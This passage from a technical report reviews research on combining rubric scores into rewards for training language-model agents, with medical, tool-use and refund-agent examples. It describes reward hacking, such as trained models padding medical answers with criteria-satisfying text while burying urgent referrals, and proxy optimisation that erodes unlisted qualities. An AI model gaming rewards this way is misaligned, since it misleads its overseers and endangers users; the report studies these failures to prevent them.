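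Doctors provided more independent evidence. In 97 blind comparisons, they preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases and judged its information gathering more complete in 90.7%. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points on two versions of an outside benchmark, AgentClinic, but neither gain was statistically significant. Comparison with the doctors' preferences also revealed a bias in the automated scoring. A related judge, which used rubrics written for each case, generally scored the trained agent higher even where the doctors did not prefer it. The agent's median lead on a five-point scale was 0.31 in those cases and 0.61 where the doctors did prefer it.

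None of these results shows that dividing the reward helped, because no experiment changed the reward's structure. We cannot tell whether six dimensions work better than one overall grade, whether these weights are better than equal ones, or whether eight judge calls train a better agent than one. The only ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces part of a method) compares training with putting five good consultations in the untrained model's prompt. Training did better on all four measures, with 0.927 against 0.843 for management, for example, which supports reinforcement learning over examples in a prompt. Intake improved fastest, but training also included 5,000 scenarios designed to exercise history-taking. Those could explain the improvement, so it isn't clear evidence for scoring intake separately. A fair test would train the same model on the same scenarios with a single overall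 grade, then ask doctors to compare the two agents.

### How finely to divide a skill

A better test of separate scores comes from IBM. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four small language models to make sequences of tool calls on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop. Programs compute all five scores by running the calls and comparing them with a reference solution:

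| Score | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Average over all calls of three equal parts: the tool exists, the required arguments are present and of the right type, the call runs without error | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Share of the reference steps that the agent completed in the right order | 0.5 |
| Tool choice | Share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference solution | 0.2 |
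| Argument values | Share of values that match the reference, averaged over matched calls | 0.1 |
| Efficiency | −0.5 × (calls over budget ÷ budget) | 0.15 |

The score for tool choice was added because models in pilot runs soon learned to make valid calls but still often chose the wrong tool. The validity score did little to correct this, because a call to an irrelevant tool can still be valid. The coverage score rewarded the right tool only if the call also included all the right argument names, so the models rarely earned it early in training. The separate score rewards choosing the right tool even before the model can get the argument names right.

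Two of the other scores address weaknesses in the coverage score. Coverage checks argument names but not their values, so a refund for the wrong amount would earn full credit. The argument-value score checks for such errors. Coverage also encourages unnecessary calls, because each extra call is another chance to match a reference step. The efficiency score discourages this but leaves some room to explore, since its budget is 1.5 times the number of reference calls, rounded up.

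Applying this reward to the refund agent shows how much the weights still matter. Suppose the reference solution has three calls: look up the order, check the policy and issue the refund. The agent makes those three calls and also lists the shop's products, which it didn't need to do. All four calls run, but one of the two values in the refund call is wrong, namely the amount. The scores are

validity = 1, coverage = 1, efficiency = 0 (four calls, budget of five)
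tool choice = 3/4
argument values = (1 + 1 + ½) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83
total = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.83 ≈ 1.23

A perfect attempt earns a reward of 1.3. The harmless extra call lowers the reward by 0.05, while paying the customer the wrong amount, a more serious error, lowers it by less than 0.02. A shop would need to give the amount a much larger weight or check it separately.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, without each score in turn. The table gives the change in points on three benchmarks of tool use:

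| Score removed | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| Coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Efficiency | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Tool choice | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Argument values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |

Removing the tool-choice score lowered all three results and caused the largest total loss, which fits the explanation from the pilot runs. But these results come from one model, and much of the difference may be due to chance. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B's result on BFCL Multi-Turn fell by 6.4 points when the researchers changed the language model that generated the training data, and they still described the overall results as within noise. A loss of 6.0 points on the same benchmark is therefore suggestive at best. The table also shows that a score can help on one benchmark and hurt on another, as the score for argument values did.

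Scoring intermediate skills is risky because the agent may pursue them for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a goal with a very large reward but then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the reward function also gives even a small reward for being in a useful intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. A refund agent that got a point for every record it opened would have a similar incentive to keep opening records. It is safer to reward the agent once per attempt for having found the necessary facts.

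These cases suggest that part of a skill is worth scoring separately if it is lagging and the existing scores don't reward progress on it. Otherwise, a separate score mainly adds another weight to set and another measure for the agent to exploit.

### What happens to qualities nobody listed

However carefully developers divide the skills, they will leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effect of such omissions with a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one, but resources are too limited for all the attributes to be high at once. The person gives a machine a proxy, a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

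Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. One possible path is then

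| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement were too low. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while the true utility falls, eventually to below its starting level. Someone who checked the system halfway through would have good reason to let it continue.

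The first theorem explains why the omitted attributes end at zero. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the machine could raise its proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

The second theorem covers how bad the outcome can be. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above a fixed level. Under this assumption, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation that avoids this result.

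These theorems assume that the attributes compete for resources and that optimisation continues to the limit. An omitted attribute that uses none of the agent's resources need not get worse, and training runs usually stop well before the limit. But attributes do compete in language-model agents, because everything these agents do uses limited text and time. Liévin and colleagues observed that without a penalty for long consultations, their agent worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms. The clinical scores rewarded thorough questions but did not account for the patient's time.

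### Judge errors and missing criteria

A rising reward can therefore be misleading, either because the judge credits things the agent didn't do or because the rubric, even when applied correctly, leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical and scientific questions, with a different rubric for each question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies marked the answers again, but their marks weren't used in training.

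To find judge errors, the researchers kept the rubric fixed and compared the judges. Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were passes that the panel's majority rejected, versus 4.8% for the stronger judge. The weak judge's errors mattered more as training went on. At the start, all three panel members rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited from one checkpoint to the next. By the end, all three rejected 65%. For the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

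The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge accepted something that the answer had only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Splitting a criterion such as "gives the reason and the deadline for appeal" into two should reduce errors of the first type, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

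To find missing criteria, they asked the same three panel models to compare the trained medical model with the original, once with the rubric and once without it. The trained model came from a run with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Judge error is unlikely to explain such a reversal, because the same models gave both verdicts. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

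| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers met more of the criteria but also contained more false claims. No experiment changed the balance of the rubrics to test this explanation, so the evidence is only correlational.

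The comparison without a rubric was not fully neutral, because the panel still scored five listed qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness. It was also told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The experiment therefore compared two sets of criteria, and the second favoured the qualities that the first had neglected. Most people would want those qualities in medical advice, so the finding still matters, but the 78.4% figure depends partly on the instructions. No doctors took part in this comparison, and each configuration had only one training run.

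The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics that give 76.1% of the weight to criteria for including something. The overall rating given without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The trained model's score on the HealthBench rubrics rose over the same period, so scores on even an expert-written rubric can improve while a broader judgement declines slightly.

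A developer can use the same two comparisons to decide what to fix. If a stronger judge with the same rubric gives much lower marks, the training judge needs replacing or its criteria need clearer wording. If the stronger judge agrees with the marks but people who compare whole answers prefer the untrained model, the rubric needs new criteria. For the refund agent's letters, the new criteria might require that every statement match the records and that everything in the letter be relevant to the case. The list may need further changes as the agent adapts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain from optimisation that would eventually do harm if the proxy stayed fixed.

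## Choosing the rule that combines the scores

Once the developer trusts the score for every attribute, they must choose how to combine the scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default for rubrics, with weights when some criteria matter more than others. Other rules limit how much a strength can make up for a weakness, such as careful research making up for a wrong decision. Each rule changes which improvements increase the agent's reward the most.

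### What each rule rewards

Suppose a checker scores two attempts on gathering information, using tools and deciding, each from 0 to 1. The even attempt scores (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), and the uneven one scores (1, 1, 0.1) because its research and tool use are perfect but its decision is almost entirely wrong.

| Rule | Formula for scores r₁ … rₙ | Uneven attempt | Even attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) ÷ n | 0.70 | 0.70 |
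| Geometric mean | (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | n ÷ (1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Gate at 0.5 on the last score | the mean if rₙ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it gives the two attempts the same score. Every other rule in the table ranks the even attempt higher.

The rules also differ in how much a small rise in one score adds to the total. For score k, the gain per unit is

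weighted sum: wₖ
geometric mean G: G ÷ (n × rₖ)
harmonic mean H: H² ÷ (n × rₖ²)
minimum: 1 if rₖ is the lowest score, otherwise 0

Under a weighted sum, a one-point improvement in a given score adds the same amount to the reward whatever the other scores are. Under the geometric mean, if one score is 0.1 and another is 1, a small change in the lower score affects the reward ten times as much as an equal change in the higher one. Under the harmonic mean, it affects the reward a hundred times as much. With either mean, an agent that researches well but makes poor decisions therefore gains much more from improving its decisions than its research. The minimum is the extreme case, since only the lowest score counts.

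A gate keeps the total at 0 until a chosen score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, raising the uneven attempt's decision score from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, but raising it to 0.5 lifts the total from 0 to 0.83. Once the threshold is met, the total is the ordinary mean, so strong research can again make up for a mediocre decision. A gate suits a requirement with a clear pass mark. It can also withhold a bonus, such as one for brevity, until the answer is correct.

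Most rubric criteria are pass-or-fail, and with marks of only 0 and 1 the differences between several of these rules disappear. The geometric mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean (which is 0 by convention if any score is 0) all give 1 when every criterion passes and 0 otherwise. A less drastic option is to sort the criteria into groups, multiply the marks within each group and add across groups:

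reward = Σₖ Wₖ × (product of the marks in group k) ÷ Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the weight of group k, and it counts only if all the group's criteria hold. The formula is a weighted sum if each criterion has its own group, and all-or-nothing if all the criteria share one group.

The four attempts from the start of the report show the benefits and drawbacks of a stricter rule. Their marks for information, tools and decision were A (1,1,0), B (0,1,1), C (1,0,0) and D (0,1,0), and adding the marks gave A and B the same advantage. If an attempt receives its total only when its decision is correct, the rewards become 0, 2, 0 and 0. B's advantage is then +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update no longer reinforces A's wrong answer. But A now ties with C and D, and its sound research earns nothing. If an attempt needs all three marks to receive any reward, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing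 from the group.

### One overall verdict in place of a sum

A developer can also leave the combining to the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the company Scale AI, compared this with adding. For the sum, a judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and a program computed

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is the mark for criterion j. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. For the overall verdict, the judge read the answer with the whole rubric and the importance labels and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. No formula sets the trade-offs in that rating, so a developer can't work out in advance what a given improvement will earn.

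Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones. The overall verdict gave the strongest results. They write that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle" and hard to tune but offer more control and are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to the developer.

This result is only weak evidence for the overall verdict, because GPT-4o-mini judged answers against a rubric both in training and on the medical test, HealthBench. A model that had learned to satisfy this judge by covering many criteria would have done well. The rubric clearly helped, though. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, models trained on an overall rating scored 35.9% when the judge had a rubric and 23.9% when it had none.

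Another of their experiments is relevant to two ways of stopping minor criteria from outweighing major ones. The model trained with the full rubric scored 37.2% on HealthBench. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, so the labels made little difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the minor criteria helped training, at least as measured by HealthBench.

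### Changing the rule and keeping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule. It trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO for 300 steps, using medical rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria, and then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These check whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

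When the reward was a weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness also fell sharply, to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. In repeat runs of the smaller model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the original. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before it said to call an ambulance.

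#### Why a sum favours the easy criteria

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

Σ wᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

A small rise in pᵢ therefore always raises the reward by wᵢ ÷ Σ w times that rise, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. A correct decision about urgency may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. The model can then raise its reward most easily by adding reminders, which it can already write, rather than by improving its decisions about urgency, which take clinical reasoning that it often gets wrong.

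If the criteria form groups that must hold together, and the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, a small rise in pᵢ earns

(Wₖ ÷ Σ W) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and three of them form a group about urgency that earns reward only when all three are met. Under a weighted sum, meeting any one criterion adds 0.1 to the reward. With grouping, meeting the third urgency criterion adds an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24, if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time. If it meets one of those two only 10% of the time, the average gain falls to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.03. Grouping thus more than doubles the reward for completing a nearly finished group and removes most of the reward for meeting an easy criterion when another in its group is rarely met.

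This argument concerns which behaviour earns more, and it doesn't prove that training will find that behaviour. The researchers therefore checked the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in hundredths of the maximum:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
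| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer scores much higher if it drops its most important advice and mentions one more medical term. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for mentioning terms.

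The last column shows ProRubric, the researchers' own method. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail however good the rest of the answer is. The failure clauses explain why a needless test lowers the score so much more under ProRubric. Deleting the key advice lowers it by only 2.2 points, probably in part because many of the affected groups had already failed and their scores could not fall further.

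This kind of test needs a judge and a few hundred edited answers but no training run. The refund developer could run one by deleting the decision from good letters or adding irrelevant policy quotations to them, then checking that the reward falls.

#### What happened after training

The researchers trained the smaller model with several versions of the reward. Each result below is an average of three runs:

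| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall verdict | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
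| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, about a third. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points, so long answers were not the main cause. Changing the weights didn't help either, even with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily, formatting and duplicate criteria given no weight, and needless tests penalised. When scores are summed, many criteria with small weights can still outweigh a critical one.

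Strictness was not essential. ProRubric did just as well when each group could earn partial credit, and the overall verdict, which has no hard conditions, matched it. In all these versions, the judge no longer scores each small criterion in isolation. The judge in the grouped version read each group's criteria together and returned one verdict, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the combining rule from the effect of judging criteria together. Multiplying the original separate verdicts might have given a different result.

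#### How far the explanation goes

None of the rules in the table brought appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds scores across groups, so extra material still raises the total score, and answers grew from 3,000 characters with the original model to 9,800 with ProRubric. Two judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved the model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one judge preferred the original model's answer in 33% of pairs and the other in 80%.

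A mild penalty for drifting from the original model helped ProRubric much more than it helped the weighted sum. With this penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty restored most of the weighted sum's appropriateness score, but only by keeping the model close to the original.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar reversal on criteria missing from the rubric, and one experiment suggests that missing criteria matter here too. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and raised ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion covers nearly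 the same things as the physicians' criteria. For a developer, however, it is good evidence that adding the missing criterion and changing the aggregation work better together than either does alone.

The effect also depends on the task. On a broader measure of appropriateness, training on a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, naming an item without adding substance earned 32% as much as adding substance, compared with 7% in writing, which was not detectably different from zero. This difference is consistent with the score falling in medicine and rising in writing. It doesn't explain the drop in science, where naming items earned nothing. There, the model added correct material that nobody had asked for, which the sum also rewarded. Grouping the original criteria helped little in science,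 and ProRubric's rewritten groups did better. The researchers don't explain the improvement in writing.

All the main scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On an existing test set, its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, close to an average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it was 0.45 against 0.57. The fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum varies greatly with the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. With a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and simple grouping scored slightly higher than ProRubric, at 22.4 against 20.3. By all three judges' scores, the weighted sum made answers less appropriate and the other rules did less harm. The evidence that ProRubric's rewriting improves on simple grouping is much weaker.

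### Gates, prerequisites and strict criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike. Often a developer knows more than that, for example that two criteria are essential and the rest are welcome extras. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei paper on models that answer questions about images, use this knowledge as a gate. Each criterion gets a score sₖ from 0 to 1, and the reward is

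m × Σ wₖsₖ

where m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise m is 1. A separate check also sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

Suppose the refund agent's letter has two essential criteria, the right decision (weight 0.4) and the right amount (0.3), and two extras, a clear next step (0.2) and a polite tone (0.1). A letter that is perfect except for the wrong amount earns 0.7 under a weighted sum and 0 under this gate. If the amount is half right, perhaps because the letter gives the correct total but misstates one item, the reward is 0.85. If the decision is also only half right, the reward is 0, because the gate allows only one partial failure on the essential criteria.

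Yu and colleagues compared their full method with a reward for the final answer alone, using three sets of training data. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose modestly, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Each figure comes from the training checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks. The gate's contribution is unknown, because the method also added a rubric and rescaled the scores, and no experiment removed only the gate.

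#### When one criterion depends on another

A letter that cites a payment record deserves credit for using evidence only if it reports the record correctly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such dependencies between criteria as a graph. Before training, a language model marks which criteria in the rubric are prerequisites for others and which apply only in some circumstances. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

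Their method, GEAR, discounts a criterion when its prerequisites are doubtful. If the judge gives criterion i a score of pᵢ, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × product over prerequisites j of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ]

The factor λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

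Suppose the judge scores the letter's use of evidence at 0.9, and accuracy is a strong prerequisite. If accuracy scores 0.9, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 0.83. If accuracy scores 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25, whereas a hard gate would reduce it to zero.

They trained two models with the same criteria and three rules, averaging over three benchmarks and three runs:

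| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest that judge error is the cause, because one mistaken "fail" on a prerequisite removes deserved credit from every criterion that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that criteria deserved when their prerequisites were met, while GEAR kept 65%. In an automated test, GEAR allowed slightly more undeserved credit than hard gates, but far less than the weighted sum.

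The graph's links also have to be correct. On HealthBench, GEAR scored 62.9 with its own graph but 55.8 with the links randomly rearranged, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7. Reviewers checked 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but nobody measured how many links were missing.

A simpler method, which produced about half of GEAR's gain, is to write each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, for instance "uses evidence, provided the facts are correct", and then add the marks as usual. The average score across both models was 66.5 with the original criteria, 70.2 with the rewritten ones and 73.3 with GEAR. A developer with a small rubric might reasonably rewrite the criteria first and build a graph only if that isn't enough.

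These results seem to conflict with the medical study, where requiring every criterion in a group to be met improved both measures. The number of separate verdicts may explain the difference. If a judge correctly passes a satisfied criterion 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all five criteria passes five separate checks only 59% of the time. A judge that reads the five criteria together and gives one verdict doesn't multiply its errors this way. Neither study tested this explanation.

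#### Strict criteria for agent safety

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies strict criteria to agents that use tools, where one forbidden call can do harm that good behaviour elsewhere doesn't undo. It scores each attempt on four attributes: safe choice of tools, safe arguments (the values passed to the tools), a safe final response, and helpfulness. Programs check almost all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a prohibited tool, and a judge decides only whether a response counts as a refusal. If the agent violates a strict criterion, the whole attribute receives a penalty score. *RUBAS* then adds the four scores, using weights that depend on whether the request is harmful, sensitive or ordinary.

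A high score on one attribute can therefore still offset a low score on another, although this is impossible within an attribute. For a sensitive request, the weights are 2.5 for tools, 2.0 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness, and attribute scores run from −1 to 1. If the penalty score is −1, an agent that calls a prohibited tool but does everything else perfectly scores (−2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5) ÷ 8.5, or about 0.41. This is well below the maximum of 1, but it may be higher than the score of a cautious attempt that does badly on several attributes. A developer who wants to prevent offsetting between attributes needs a gate on the total as well.

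On four safety benchmarks, RUBAS lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the model's tool-use score fell from 83.7 to 79.5. Training on simple rules about refusing and calling tools lowered risk only to 24.2%, with a tool-use score of 80.8. On the larger Qwen3-14B, RUBAS's advantage in risk shrank to 1.6 points, with 24.8% against 26.4% for the simple rules. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the simple rules broke the model's ability to call tools, while RUBAS preserved it.

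Loye and colleagues removed one attribute at a time and found that the attributes can affect the safety score in opposite directions. On Qwen3-8B, removing the score for a safe response lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, while removing the score for safe arguments raised it by 6.2 points but lowered the tool score by 3.8. They didn't remove the strict criteria, so the experiment supports scoring several attributes but doesn't show how much the strictness adds.

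### When strict rules leave nothing to learn from

A strict rule can correctly identify good attempts and still provide a poor training signal. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the two simplest rules for pass-or-fail criteria, the product of the marks and their mean. The product is 1 only when an attempt meets every criterion, which a weak model may never do. The mean gives credit for partial success, but it can again give the same score to attempts that met different criteria.

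The problem grows quickly with the number of criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten, and the agent meets each one independently 80% of the time. It meets all ten in only 11% of attempts, and 40% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If it meets each criterion half the time, more than 99% of groups contain none. GRPO gets no training signal from groups without a success.

Training runs show the same pattern. In the medical study, putting all the criteria in one group gave good appropriateness but lower coverage than using several groups of criteria, and 63% to 66% of the sampled groups had identical rewards. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports that an outcome reward of 0 or 1 left most groups without a useful signal, while a summed rubric kept producing one and led to better results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

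All-or-nothing rewards can still win when the model succeeds often enough. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with three rewards: 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the share of criteria met, or the average of these two. The scores are percentages of answers that meet every criterion:

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier conversation | System instructions | Average |
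|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper gives the last average as 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8, which would make the mixed reward the worst of the three. The all-or-nothing reward scored best overall, but two circumstances favoured it. The original model already met every criterion on about half the test prompts, so successes were probably common in training too. The benchmark also counts only complete success, as this reward does. Even so, rewarding the share of criteria met worked better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

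Before training, a developer can estimate how much learning signal a strict rule would remove by sampling eight or sixteen attempts per task from the original model and counting the tasks on which every attempt gets the same reward. If a gate on the refund agent's decision gives every attempt zero on most tasks, the developer can lower the threshold, allow partial credit, or begin with easier cases. If the agent decides correctly in about half its attempts, the gate removes little signal. The developer could then divide the criteria for the agent's letters into two or three sets, so that a polite tone doesn't make up for a missing reason.

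How much each attribute counts depends on the judge's scores as well as on the rule and its weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* finds that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally, because a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. If a judge scores success at 0.9 and failure at 0.1 on one criterion, but at 0.6 and 0.4 on another, succeeding instead of failing on the first raises an equally weighted sum four times as much as it does on the second.

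*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) argues that assigning each criterion a fixed number of points reflects how much it should matter, but not how well it distinguishes the attempts being scored. The paper's alternative adapts a statistical model of exams, in which a correct answer to a hard question that separates strong students from weak ones is better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. This method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is plausible for the clarity of a letter but less so for an agent whose research, tool use and decisions can succeed or fail separately.

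## Keeping one score from outweighing the others by its scale

A developer who gives two attributes equal weights usually wants them to matter equally, but their influence also depends on how much each score varies. If one score runs from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, an attempt can gain six points on the first and only one on the second. Two scores with the same range can also differ in influence if the judge scores one criterion more decisively than the other. Some corrections adjust the judge's scores before a program adds them up, while others change how the training algorithm turns the scores into advantages.

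### Equal weights, unequal gains

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the reward gain of criterion k as

Δₖ = average score of attempts that meet the criterion − average score of attempts that do not

Any score Dₖ from the judge then splits exactly into three parts:

Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

Here aₖ is the average score of attempts that fail the criterion, and Yₖ is 1 if this attempt truly meets it and 0 if not. The residual εₖ is the difference between this attempt's score and the average score of attempts with the same Yₖ. If a program averages K such scores, meeting criterion k raises the reward by Δₖ ÷ K on average. Doubling a criterion's gain Δₖ therefore has the same effect as doubling its weight.

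The paper's scores measure the judge's confidence as the log probability that it answers "yes" minus the log probability that it answers "no", so they have no upper or lower limit. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of about 9.3. Reducing each score to pass or fail left the gains unequal, partly because a judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others. They then averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

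Suppose the judge scores two of the refund agent's letters. Letter 1 gives the right decision and the reason for it but is curt. Letter 2 is polite, but its decision is wrong and it gives no reason. The judge is much surer about tone than about the other two criteria:

| | Right decision | Reason given | Polite tone | Mean |
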